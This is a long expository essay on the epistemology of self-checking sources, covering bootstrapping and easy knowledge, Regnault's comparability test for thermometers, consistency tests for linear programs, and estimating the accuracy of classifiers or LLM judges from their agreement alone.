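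Graham and Lyons, who like Alston connect justification with reliability, would probably say that the technicians had no defeater. On their account, a person has a defeater if a good way of forming beliefs is available to her and would probably produce the defeater from states she is already in. They require that she already be in those states so that an unopened encyclopaedia nearby does not justify her in believing everything printed in it. The empty tube would require a new observation, so it does not meet this condition. But if a technician could easily recall that a hundred very different patients had almost the same potassium level yesterday, she would already have a defeater. The harder this was to recall, the less it would reduce her justification.

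This account revises a proposal by Alvin Goldman, who asked whether the person would have given up the belief if she had used another reliable process available to her. Bob Beddor objected that someone with an irrational distrust of a reliable informant would keep her belief whatever he told her, although his evidence plainly counts against it. Graham and Lyons therefore ask instead what she would be justified in believing, so a person who stubbornly ignores a defeater still has one.

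### A source that counts against itself

If a source is basic, any evidence that it is unreliable must come at least partly from the source itself. That seems paradoxical, because if the source is unreliable, there seems to be little reason to trust its evidence of unreliability.

Pollock gives an example in which Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink. People generally tell the truth, but Robert becomes unreliable in the presence of pink elephants. If we accept his statement, we have reason to think that the elephant is pink, and therefore that Robert is unreliable and we should not accept his statement. If we reject it, we have no reason to think that a pink elephant is there, and therefore no reason to distrust Robert, so we should accept his statement.

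Pollock's solution is to label each step in the reasoning "defeated" or "undefeated". A step is undefeated exactly when the steps it rests on are undefeated and all its defeaters are defeated. No complete labelling of Robert's case obeys this rule. Pollock therefore allows labellings with gaps, if they are as complete as the rule permits, and accepts a step only if every such labelling marks it undefeated. The claim that the elephant looks pink and the conclusion that Robert is unreliable at the moment both fail this test, so we should accept neither.

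In an earlier version of his theory, Pollock rejected only the final step, that Robert is unreliable, and kept the premises from which it followed. He abandoned that version because it makes no sense to accept the premises of a valid deduction and reject its conclusion. The new rule also covers a circle of three witnesses in which Jones calls Smith unreliable, Smith calls Robertson unreliable, and Robertson calls Jones unreliable. If Smith also says that it is raining, the rule requires us to suspend judgement about the rain.

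A source can lose our trust without giving us good reason to believe that it is unreliable. Someone who wants to keep trusting it cannot dismiss its evidence against itself by calling the source unreliable, because that would be a reason to stop trusting it.

Often the puzzle does not arise. When Roxanne's gauge gives two incompatible readings, she can conclude that at least one is wrong without trusting either. She relies on her eyes and memory for what the needle did, and on logic to conclude that the readings can't both be right. The puzzle also doesn't arise for people who learned by looking that appearances at dusk are misleading, because they trusted their close-up observations and doubted other ones.

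### Defeaters of defeaters, and practices that have never looked

A defeater can have defeaters of its own. Suppose the woman who heard about the red lights then learns that an electrician had cut the power before she looked at the wall. The report about the lights is now, in Pollock's terms, defeated outright. It no longer gives her a reason to distrust the wall's colour, so the wall's red appearance supports her original belief again.

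Now suppose that two equally reliable electricians disagree about whether the power was on. She should not believe that it was on, but she cannot go back to trusting the colour either. Pollock calls a defeater in this position provisionally defeated, and it can still make other beliefs unacceptable. Matching the evidence against a source with equally good evidence on the other side is therefore not enough to restore trust in it. Defeaters of defeaters can also have defeaters of their own, and so on. Graham and Lyons suggest that the later defeaters in such a chain usually matter less, because people find them harder to think of.

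But a person has defeaters to weigh only if she has come across some. People who never look for reasons against their beliefs will seldom have any, so their beliefs easily meet Alston's condition for justification, that nothing overrides them. Mullen imagines a world, Epistopia, where nobody has ever had to give up a belief. No one there has noticed a contradiction between two of their own beliefs or met anyone who disagreed with them. Its philosophers know that beliefs could conflict in principle, but as far as they can tell, all their ways of forming beliefs are perfectly reliable.

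This is the thought experiment behind Mullen's claim that everyone who forms beliefs starts out practically rational. In our world, he says, the fact that a practice is not socially established is a powerful undercutting defeater, because we have learned from experience, as the Epistopians have not, that such practices usually fail.

His description leaves open how many of their beliefs are false. In one version of Epistopia, neighbours constantly measure the same fields, compare results, and always agree. In another, each question comes up only once, one person answers it, and everyone takes her word. Neither population knows of a defeater. The neighbours' agreement gives them some evidence that they are not making scattered mistakes, though they could still share an error. The people in the other version would find no disagreement however often they were wrong. It may be practically rational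 for them to carry on, as Mullen argues, but they cannot infer that there is no defeater just because they know of none. That inference is only as strong as their chance of finding a defeater if there were one.

Alston thought the survival of a practice was some evidence in its favour. In a passage Mullen quotes, he says a practice would probably not have lasted for generations among many people unless it put them in touch with some part of reality. This is plausible for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, since people who do it badly fall ill. It is much less plausible for the village that dreams about its goats, if most of the goats come home whether or not the dreams are accurate.

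## Why failing an internal check shows more than passing it

If the villagers counted how often their dreams disagreed, they could set an upper limit on the dreams' accuracy. Suppose they look for answers to 100 questions in their dreams, each on two different nights, and the two answers contradict each other for 30 of the questions. At least one answer in each contradictory pair must be false, so at most 170 of the 200 answers are true, and the dreams are at most 85 per cent accurate. In general, if a fraction c of the pairs conflict, accuracy can be no higher than 1 − c/2.

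The villagers can work this out without trusting the dreams. They do have to trust their own tally and be sure that the right answer stayed the same from one night to the next, and the latter is far from obvious when the question is about goats.

The real figure could be well below 85 per cent, since any of the 70 pairs that agree may consist of two false answers. If all 100 pairs had agreed, the dreams' accuracy could have been anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. If the questions are all yes-or-no, conflicts also guarantee some true answers, because one answer in each contradictory pair must be right. Thirty conflicts would then put accuracy between 15 and 85 per cent.

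Some checks compare answers to different questions. If a surveyor measures the three angles of a triangular field and they add up to 186 degrees, her errors total 6 degrees, so at least one angle is wrong by 2 degrees or more. If she had measured one angle 3 degrees too large and another 3 degrees too small, the total would have been 180 and she would have noticed nothing. But she would catch an instrument that added 2 degrees to every angle. An internal check can therefore reveal a steady error if the error upsets a relation that the true answers must satisfy. A stretched tape that makes every side come out 2 per cent too short upsets no such relation, because the measured triangle has the same shape as the real one. She would not find the error by comparing the sides with one another or with the angles.

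### Roxanne's perfect record

Roxanne knows her fuel level only from her gauge, so she can give the gauge a perfect record without any risk of finding a mistake. Jonathan Vogel invented her in 2000 to argue against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In his story the gauge is reliable, but Roxanne has no reason to think so or to think otherwise. When the needle points to full, she believes that the gauge reads full and, because she trusts it, that the tank is full. She concludes from these two beliefs that the reading was correct. After doing this on many days, she infers that the gauge is always correct, and hence reliable.

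Every step seems acceptable under reliabilism, because her eyesight and the gauge are both reliable and there is nothing wrong with her deductions or her induction. Yet she has never compared the gauge with anything.

Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* shows that the problem remains even if Roxanne doesn't use induction. Suppose she knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. After a single reading, she can conclude that the gauge was right and therefore that it is reliable. It is also hard to maintain that she may believe each reading but may not conclude that the gauge is reliable. Barnett supposes that the gauge has five possible readings. A gauge that picked among them at random would have about one chance in ten million of being right ten days in a row. So if Roxanne were justified in believing that all ten readings were correct, she could hardly go on wondering whether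 the gauge was random. Barnett therefore thinks she should not have believed the reading on the first day.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism. It affects any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before she knows the source is reliable, including theories that make knowledge depend on evidence. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge. On such a theory, a woman who sees a red wall could rule out that it is a white wall under red lights without checking the lights, just by reasoning that the wall is red and therefore not white.

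The problem remains even if her beliefs about the wall and her belief that her eyes are reliable become knowledge together, once they fit into a coherent whole. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, James Van Cleve pointed out that she could still get there by exactly the same steps. He thought that philosophers have to choose between easy knowledge and scepticism, and he preferred easy knowledge.

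### Investigations that cannot go wrong

Anyone who accepts Van Cleve's choice should ask what is wrong with bootstrapping. Titelbaum starts from the old idea that an investigation cannot support a conclusion it could not have undermined. He imagines that Roxanne's brother drives the car or adds fuel every day, so she can learn nothing from patterns in the readings. She then knows before she starts that she will count the reading as correct whatever the needle shows.

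Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation, in which a person starts with no justification for the claim she is investigating. She knows that she will not end up with justification for denying it, and that if it is true, she will end up with justification for believing it. He holds that a correct theory of justification would not allow such investigations, apart from a few special cases. One exception involves memory loss, since someone who is about to forget the evidence against a claim may know that the claim will soon look better to her.

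His main example is a king who has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester, on pain of death, to tell the court about his conquests. If the jester has had any, the stories must be true, and if he hasn't, he must make up convincing ones. The jester is a ladies' man and everything he says is true, but it would be absurd for the king to think that this settled the matter.

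The conditions concern what the person knows beforehand, so they do not count against ordinary research. Someone who drills for oil where there is oil is, in a sense, bound to find it, but he does not know that when he starts.

Jonathan Weisberg offered a different diagnosis, which also covers people who have good reason to trust their instruments. In Barnett's version of Weisberg's example, Charles knows that his barometer is either perfect or right 95 per cent of the time, and he thinks these equally likely. For a hundred days he treats each reading as certain, and then he concludes that the barometer has made no mistakes. A barometer that is right 95 per cent of the time has only about a 1 in 170 chance of making no mistakes in a hundred days, so Charles decides that his must be perfect.

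Under Weisberg's No Feedback principle, roughly, the conclusions a person draws from her data cannot support a further claim more strongly than the data do. Charles's data are a hundred readings of "high" or "low", and he would expect much the same readings from either kind of barometer. Barnett's own remedy is for Charles to be 97.5 per cent confident in each reading, the average of the two possible reliabilities. A hundred readings then give him no reason to change his mind about which kind he owns.

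Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think Weisberg's blanket ban goes too far, and that fairly modest restrictions on such reasoning would be enough to protect reliabilism. They have a point, at least in that real drivers are seldom like Roxanne. The needle normally drops as you drive and goes back up when you fill the tank. Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, counts this as an independent check that most people carry out without thinking. To rule out that check, he suggests imagining that Roxanne never drives her family's car and only switches it on each day to look at the gauge.

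Roxanne's procedure is flawed because she compares each reading with a belief she took from that same reading. If she read the gauge twice within a minute, that would be a real check, because the two readings might differ. Titelbaum's complaint therefore applies to an internal check only with respect to errors the check could not have exposed.

### What reliabilists say about Roxanne

Reliabilists can either deny that their theory allows bootstrapping, or accept that it does and argue that this is less bad than it looks. In *Reliabilism, bootstrapping, and epistemic circularity*, Briesen (2013) finds problems with every version of the acceptance strategy and considers denial more promising.

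Hilary Kornblith argued that whether bootstrapping justifies Roxanne's conclusion depends on how she selects her sources. If she reasons this way about any source she comes across, she will vouch for many bad ones, so her method is unreliable and by reliabilist standards it does not justify her conclusion. But if she is somehow sensitive to the difference and bootstraps only when the source is good, Kornblith thought her conclusion would be justified and reliabilists should be willing to say so. Bondy replies that the credit would then belong to her and not to the argument, just as a bad hockey stick would still be bad if Wayne Gretzky played very well with it.

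In *Against epistemic circularity* (2011), Bondy also rejects Alston's claim that a reliable source's own record can justify trust in it. He objects that a crystal-ball gazer can give an argument of the same form, and that an argument nobody can tell apart from a bad one gives no reason to believe its conclusion. He compares relying on such an argument to sniffing milk with a heavy cold. The milk would smell of nothing whether it was fresh or sour, so the lack of a sour smell is no reason to drink it.

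The milk is a good example of a check that cannot fail, but the principle behind it may rule out too much. The principle is that evidence supports nothing if it would look the same either way. In a reply published with the paper, Delaplante and Alexander point out that everything would look the same to someone a demon was systematically deceiving. On this principle, people would have no reason to believe that they are not deceived, and scepticism would follow. Delaplante and Alexander also suspect Bondy of begging the question. Alston never thought that people had to be able to tell good circular arguments from bad ones. He thought that someone who relies on her senses and a crystal-ball gazer use the same good form of induction, but that only the first starts from justified premises.

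In a later paper, Bondy answers this objection on reliabilist terms. Crystal balls, tea leaves and gut feelings can all have flawless records when each is used to check itself. There are many such sources, so someone who infers from such a record that a source is reliable will often be wrong. This way of forming beliefs is therefore unreliable, even when applied to a reliable source.

He considers the objection that the same argument would discredit perception, because people sometimes have hallucinations they cannot distinguish from accurate perceptions. He answers that accurate perceptions vastly outnumber hallucinations, whereas reliable sources do not vastly outnumber unreliable ones. That may be so, but he does not count the sources, and it is unclear how anyone could, since crystal-ball gazing might be one source or a separate source for each gazer. His argument is convincing as a warning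 against trusting any source just because it has a clean record of this kind, but less convincing as a proof that no such record could ever justify anything.

### Asking Hank whether Hank is honest

Michael Bergmann tried to separate harmless circularity from the harmful kind. He thought a source could support belief in its own reliability, but only if the person neither doubted the source nor ought to. In one of his examples of the harmful kind, a juror who is worried about a witness called Hank says the matter is settled when he hears that Hank has claimed to be trustworthy.

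Bondy changes the story so that the juror is a trusting man with no doubts about Hank and no reason for any. Out of curiosity, the juror wonders what reasons there are for trusting Hank, and somebody tells him that Hank calls himself reliable. Bondy thinks the juror has obviously learned nothing, although on Bergmann's account this circularity should be harmless. Bondy also finds it strange that, on Bergmann's account, a sceptic could not use his senses to support their own reliability while he doubted them, but could if he stopped thinking about the matter.

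Delaplante and Alexander are less sure about Hank. Suppose someone asks him the way to the courthouse, and he says he is no good at directions but will do his best. Most people would then trust his directions less. If what Hank says about himself can lower trust in his directions, they argue, it might also raise that trust a little when he says he knows the way.

A calculation by Barnett helps show why failing an internal check is more informative than passing it. On an imaginary island, knights answer every question correctly and fools answer at random. Carol meets an islander she thinks is equally likely to be either, and asks whether he is a knight. If he says yes, the probability that he is one rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because a fool would say yes only half the time. If he says no, he is certainly a fool, because a knight would have said yes.

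The man Carol asks might also be a knave, who answers every question incorrectly and so also claims to be a knight. If she starts by thinking all three types equally likely, a yes leaves a probability of 40 per cent for a knight, 40 per cent for a knave and 20 per cent for a fool. She now has some evidence that he isn't a fool, but none about whether he is a knight or a knave. Bondy is therefore right about most witnesses in court, since both honest and dishonest witnesses will say that they are trustworthy. But Delaplante and Alexander are right about directions, because people who don't know the way quite often admit it.

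### Prediction and control

Alston wanted better support for sense perception than Hank's word for himself. He found it in people's success at predicting and controlling events. They can confirm this success only by using their senses, but it is not trivial. For example, astronomers use past observations to predict that an eclipse will begin at a certain minute, and people who go out to look might see only the ordinary sun. Alston called this kind of success "significant self-support".

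Richard Gale accused Alston of offering evidence for the reliability of religious practices after saying there was none. Alston replied that significant self-support only strengthened the case for thinking it practically rational to engage in a practice, and that he had not said it gave even partial epistemic justification for believing the practice reliable.

Alston also considered his argument from a practice's long survival circular, because people normally have to use a practice to find out that it is well established. But he admitted that Christian mystical practice might be an exception, since anyone can learn by ordinary observation that it is well established, without claiming to perceive God. If so, the argument would not be circular, and Alston said he could only confess that Gale was right.

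Alston may have been too modest about the senses. The eclipse could have failed to appear, and almost certainly would have if people's experiences came at random. The watchers only need to notice that what they now seem to see matches what they remember expecting to see, without assuming that they are seeing the real sun. This match is evidence that their senses are not erratic, although they still have to trust their memory.

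Seeing an eclipse at the expected minute gives people no evidence against the idea that their senses mislead them in a regular way. Sally, who thinks she is in a simulation whenever she seems to see a lake, would see the eclipse at the same minute as everybody else and would attribute its timing to the simulation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar contrast in discussing a suggestion by Alvin Goldman. People would stop trusting their vision if it were randomly unreliable, because it would produce many inconsistent beliefs, but they would go on believing it was reliable if it were systematically unreliable.

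### Three hypotheses about one gauge

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, can be used to calculate how much a passed check should change our confidence. Suppose Roxanne reads her gauge twice, a minute apart, with the engine off. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it is reliable, a 30 per cent chance that it is erratic, and a 30 per cent chance that it is biased, meaning it always reads too high by the same amount. The two readings have a 95 per cent chance of agreeing if the gauge is reliable and a 10 per cent chance if it is erratic. If it is biased, the chance is also 95 per cent, because the same error affects both readings.

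The readings agree. To update the probability of each hypothesis, Roxanne multiplies its old probability by the chance of agreement under that hypothesis, which gives 0.38, 0.03 and 0.285. She then divides each figure by their total, 0.695. If the readings had disagreed, she would have done the same with chances of 5, 90 and 5 per cent.

| Hypothesis | Before the check | If the readings agree | If they disagree |
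|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Erratic | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Steadily biased | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

Agreement almost rules out the possibility that the gauge is erratic. It makes the gauge more likely to be reliable but also more likely to be biased, and the ratio between those two probabilities is still four to three. Repeating the check hardly helps. After a second agreement, the probability that the gauge is reliable is about 0.57, and it can never rise above four sevenths, which is also about 0.57, however many times Roxanne checks. A single disagreement would have lowered that probability from 0.40 to 0.07.

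The size of that drop depends on how confident she was at the start. Suppose she had been 98 per cent sure that the gauge was reliable and had given the other two hypotheses 1 per cent each. After one disagreement she should still be about 84 per cent sure, because a freak reading from a good gauge would be a more likely explanation than a bad gauge. She would know that at least one of the two readings was wrong, but would have only weak evidence against the gauge. This is why Alston could tolerate occasional contradictions within a practice.

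To tell whether the gauge is reliable or biased, Roxanne needs a test that a biased gauge would probably fail. She could drive until the engine stops. If the gauge reads too high, it will still show some fuel when the tank is empty, but this test would be external validation.

### Witnesses who agree

Agreement can be much stronger evidence when it comes from several sources. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that if several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story may be very probable, because their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if it were false. He used this argument to defend memory, claiming that memories that fit together support one another.

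Suppose a crime has ten suspects, all equally likely to be guilty. Each witness names the right person 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Brown, the probability that Brown did it rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If a second witness independently names Brown, it rises to about 0.62, because two mistaken witnesses would usually have named different people. A third raises it to about 0.86. But if the second witness merely copied the first, his report would have matched hers whoever was guilty, so the probability stays at 0.3.

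The witnesses also have to be right more often than chance. If each were right only 10 per cent of the time, as they would be if they drew names from a hat, Brown's probability would stay at 0.1 however many of them named him.

Witnesses who never speak to one another can still share a bias. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of recognising the culprit and otherwise names Green, because his photograph was in the newspaper. Each will name Green if he is guilty, but also has a 70 per cent chance of naming him if he is innocent. When two witnesses name Green, the probability that he is guilty rises only from 0.1 to about 0.18, even though such witnesses are right 37 per cent of the time, more often than the ones who named Brown.

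Lewis's lesson does not extend to coherence in general. Witnesses' reports can support one another without being identical, and some sets of claims are more coherent than others. But Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets is more likely to be true. Their result holds even if the witnesses are independent and equally reliable, and the two sets were equally probable before anyone spoke.

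For example, two detectives each have three claims from three witnesses, and each set of claims at first had a 10 per cent chance of being all true. For the first detective, the only other possibility was that exactly two were false. For the second, there was a 20 per cent chance that exactly one was false and a 70 per cent chance that all three were. If the witnesses are good, each only a tenth as likely to make a claim when it is false as when it is true, the chance that all three claims are true rises to about 92 per cent for the first detective and about 83 per cent for the second. If the witnesses are poor, each half as likely to make a claim when it is false as when it is true, the chance is higher for the second detective, at about 35 per cent compared with about 31 per cent for the first.

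A measure of coherence depends only on how the claims fit together, which is the same whether the witnesses are good or poor. It therefore ranks the two sets the same way in both situations, and in one of them the ranking is wrong. Erik Olsson proved a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005) for witnesses who are either completely reliable or guessing at random, when nobody knows which.

Both proofs assume conditions that favour coherence, namely that the witnesses are independent and that each report carries some weight on its own. Roxanne's readings are not independent, because a bent needle would shift them all by the same amount.

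## What agreement among outputs leaves undetermined

Two hundred years ago, anyone who wanted to measure temperature was in much the same position as Roxanne with her fuel gauge. Thermometer makers marked the level of the liquid in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divided the distance between the marks into equal degrees. Two thermometers made this way agree at 0 and 100, but they can disagree in between. According to NYU lecture slides on Hasok Chang's 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26.

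To find out which liquid indicates temperature correctly, people had to know how each liquid's volume depends on temperature. They could learn that only by comparing volumes with known temperatures, and they had only thermometers to measure those temperatures. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, meaning measurement that relies on a law connecting what we can observe with what we want to know.

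In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid the problem by mixing ice-cold and boiling water in known proportions and calculating how warm the mixture should be. In a mixture he calculated to be at 40 degrees, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, and De Luc declared that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. His calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. The chemist John Dalton denied this and thought such mixtures were of little use until someone settled the question. It is hard to see how anyone could have settled it without a thermometer they already trusted.

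### Regnault's demand for comparability

The French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another in the same circumstances. This requirement, called comparability, needs no theory of heat. It assumes only that a thing has one temperature at a time. Chang holds that neither logic nor experience can justify this principle, but that we cannot accept anything that violates it as real.

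Regnault varied the kind of glass in mercury thermometers, which should make no difference to their readings. He heated thermometers made of four kinds of glass and compared them. All four read 100 at the boiling point of water, but their readings diverged at higher temperatures. The first column of the table gives the temperature on an air thermometer.

| Air | Ordinary glass | Swedish glass | Green glass | Choisy-le-Roi crystal |
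|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 149.80 | 150.15 | 150.30 | 150.40 |
| 250 | 250.05 | 251.44 | 251.85 | 253.00 |
| 350 | 354.00 | – | – | 360.50 |

Glass also expands when heated, by an amount that depends on its composition, which affects how far the mercury rises. At the highest temperature, the crystal thermometer and the ordinary glass one differed by 6.5 degrees. Regnault could tell that at least one of them was wrong without knowing the true temperature.

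An air thermometer indicates temperature by the pressure of the air enclosed in it. Regnault filled two of them to different densities, so that at the freezing point one had a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury and the other 583. When the first read 155.99 and 339.68 degrees, the second read 155.82 and 339.39. Their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees, and Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100 degrees.

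Regnault's air thermometer contained a mercury thermometer, which he used to correct for the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. He therefore seems to have relied on the instrument he had just discredited. Chang defends him on the grounds that the tubes held little air, that mercury was not far wrong at moderate temperatures, and that the test concerned only whether the final readings agreed, however he had arrived at them.

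*How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) emphasises that Regnault had shown that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, not that they were correct. If the air thermometer's scale were bent so that a reading of r meant a true temperature of r + r(100 − r)/1000, the marks at 0 and 100 would still be right, but a reading of 50 would mean 52.5 and a reading of 340 would mean about 258. The two air thermometers that read 339.68 and 339.39 would still agree, since after correction they would be only about 0.1 degrees apart. The two mercury thermometers that read 360.5 and 354 would still disagree, by about 2.5 degrees. Regnault would still have rejected mercury and kept air, and his temperatures would have been wrong by up to 80 degrees.

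Comparability also could not guarantee that exactly one type of thermometer would pass. Chang points out that every type might have failed, or that several might have passed and still disagreed. Different gases do not behave identically, and when an air thermometer read 320.7, one that Regnault had filled with another gas read 317.7.

Agreement between different types of thermometer is harder to attribute to a shared error. In 1837, Claude Pouillet measured very low temperatures with an air thermometer, a thermocouple (which uses the electric current across a heated or cooled junction of two metals) and six alcohol thermometers. With the thermocouple he found that mercury froze at −40.5 degrees, and the alcohol thermometers all came within half a degree of that. He would have missed a distortion in the scale only if it affected air, alcohol and electric current in the same way.

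The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, eventually used the theory of heat engines to define temperature in a way that did not depend on how any particular substance expands. He then worked with James Joule to connect this definition with real thermometers. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* credits them with establishing that Regnault's air thermometers agreed, for practical purposes, with the new scale. So Regnault had chosen well, but comparing more air thermometers could not have shown him that.

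### Changes that preserve what a check tests

The bent scale illustrates a general limit on internal checks. Every internal check tests for some relation among a source's outputs, such as whether two readings are equal or three angles add up to 180 degrees. If a source's outputs are all true, and a second source's outputs differ from them in a systematic way that preserves this relation, the second source will pass every test that the first one passes. Repeating the check will not help, because the two sources would get the same result on any set of outputs. An internal check can therefore determine the truth only up to changes that preserve the relation it tests.

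The surveyor's stretched tape and the fuel gauge that always reads too high both escaped detection because the errors left the tested relations intact. A second check helps if it tests a relation that the error would upset. The surveyor could find the stretch by measuring a wall whose length she already knows. Measuring the field again with the same tape and calculating its area in two ways would only test the same kind of relation more thoroughly.

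The surviving possibilities need not be equally likely. A physicist might have good reasons to think that no gas has a scale as badly bent as the one above, but those reasons would have to come from something other than the thermometers' agreement.

### A test for linear functions

Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test for programs that are supposed to compute a linear function. One can count exactly how many possibilities this test leaves open.

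Suppose a program takes three bits, such as 110, and returns one bit. Addition works bit by bit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0 and 110 + 011 = 101. A function f is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every pair of inputs x and y. There are exactly eight linear functions on three bits, one for each selection of input bits to add up, including the empty selection.

The test is to choose x and y at random, run the program on x, y and x + y, and see whether the first two outputs add up to the third. The tester doesn't need to know any correct output.

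A program's pass rate cannot be higher than the share of inputs on which the program agrees with the nearest linear function. A program that passes 99 per cent of the time therefore agrees with some linear function on at least 99 per cent of inputs.

The proof uses a score for each of the eight linear functions, which is the share of inputs on which the program agrees with the function minus the share on which it disagrees. It assumes two facts: the squares of the eight scores add up to 1, and the pass rate equals one half plus half the sum of the cubes of the scores. If the highest score is m, the sum of the cubes is at most m times the sum of the squares, and so at most m. The pass rate is therefore at most (1 + m)/2, which is the share of inputs on which the program agrees with its nearest linear function.

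But the nearest linear function may be the wrong one. Suppose a program should add the first and second bits, but a bug makes it add the first and third. On input 110 it returns 1 when the correct answer is 0. It is wrong whenever the second and third bits differ, as they do in four of the eight inputs. Yet it passes the consistency check every time, because adding the first and third bits is also linear. For example, 110 + 011 = 101, and the program's outputs for these inputs are 1, 1 and 0, which are consistent because 1 + 1 = 0.

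Any wrong linear function is wrong on exactly half the inputs. It must differ from the right one on whether to include at least one bit. Flipping that bit in any input changes the output of one function but not the other. The inputs therefore form pairs, and the two functions agree on exactly one input in each pair.

A program that is wrong only on 111 fails the test for 18 of the 64 possible choices of x and y, even though a program with four mistakes can pass all 64 if its mistakes are in the right places.

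Three correct outputs, learned in some other way, are enough to show that the second program is wrong. If the tester knows that the answers for 100, 010 and 001 are 1, 1 and 0, she can tell that the right function adds the first two bits and see that the program instead returns 1, 0 and 1. Of the 256 possible functions from three bits to one, only 8 pass all 64 checks, and only one of those matches the three known values. Without the checks, those values would have left 32 possibilities.

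The saving grows quickly with the length of the input. There are more than a million 20-bit inputs, but 20 known values are enough to fully confirm a program that passes every check. The tester has to choose inputs whose answers don't follow from one another. Knowing the answers for 100, 010 and 110 would leave two candidates, because the third answer follows from the other two. She also has to know from the start that the right function is linear.

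### Three programs and no answer key

People can sometimes work out how accurate several sources are just from how often they agree. For example, a poultry farmer has three programs that label photographs of day-old chicks as male or female. Half the chicks are male, each program is equally accurate on males and females, and the programs make their mistakes independently. The farmer does not know the sex of any chick. The first and second programs agree on 74 per cent of the chicks, the first and third on 66 per cent, and the second and third on 62 per cent.

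Two programs agree when they are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, they agree with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The algebra is easier with m = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect program, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. The probability of agreement is then (1 + m₁m₂)/2.

The three agreement rates therefore give m₁m₂ = 0.48, m₁m₃ = 0.32 and m₂m₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives m₁² = 0.64, so m₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. If m₁ is 0.8, then m₂ is 0.6 and m₃ is 0.4, so the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If m₁ is −0.8, all three signs change and the accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

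The farmer has learned a great deal without looking at a chick, but she cannot tell whether her programs are mostly right or mostly wrong, because swapping "male" and "female" in every output leaves all the agreement rates the same. (Researchers who look inside a language model for whatever behaves consistently like truth face a similar ambiguity.) Counting how often a program says "male" doesn't help either, because it will say so half the time in both cases. The count would help if she knew that 90 per cent of the chicks were male. The first program would then say "male" for 82 per cent of them if its accuracy were 0.9, and for 18 per cent if it were 0.1.

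She could also wait for some of the chicks to grow up. If all three programs call a chick male and it becomes a cockerel, the evidence favours the first solution by 84 to 1, since the probability of three correct labels is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 under the first solution and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 under the second. Without the agreement rates, she would have had to raise nearly 400 chicks to measure the first program's accuracy directly to within three percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

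In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how often doctors make mistakes when nobody knows the right diagnoses. It allows for some conditions being more common than others, and for a doctor recognising some better than others, as is usual in practice. The method can start by treating the majority opinion about each patient as correct and estimating from it how often each doctor mistakes one condition for another. It then uses these error rates to revise the diagnoses, giving more weight to the better doctors, and estimates the error rates again from the revised diagnoses. These two steps are repeated until the estimates settle.

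This method also assumes that the doctors' mistakes are independent given the patient's true condition, and it leaves the same choice between a solution and its mirror image. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies it to language models that grade the answers of other models, and chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote. This choice is reasonable if most of the judges are better than chance, which their votes cannot establish.

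Known logical relations between the answers can sometimes remove the ambiguity. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) estimated classifiers' accuracy from their agreement and from logical constraints, such as the rule that nothing can belong to two mutually exclusive classes. They assumed that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree, and that at least one must be wrong when their outputs break a constraint. On four datasets, the estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies.

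The constraint that nothing can be both a bird and a fish might help check one group of programs that decides whether a picture shows a bird and another that decides whether it shows a fish. If every program reversed yes and no, they would classify a picture of a chair as both, violating the constraint. But the constraint would not reveal a swap in which the bird detectors detected fish and the fish detectors detected birds.

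### When sources share their mistakes

The farmer's results all depend on the programs making their mistakes independently. Suppose the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but the second and third programs were trained on the same blurred photographs and tend to get the same chicks wrong. They now agree on 80 per cent of the chicks, while each still agrees with the first program as often as before. The farmer's calculation then gives accuracies of about 0.75, 0.97 and 0.82, so she would wrongly rank the first program as the least accurate.

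She couldn't detect the problem from her data, because she has three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, and the equations have a sensible solution. With a fourth program, she would have six agreement rates and only four unknowns. If all four programs were independent, m₁m₂ × m₃m₄ would have to equal m₁m₃ × m₂m₄, and a pair with shared mistakes would usually break this equality. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses a similar regularity to recover the accuracies of many classifiers at once.

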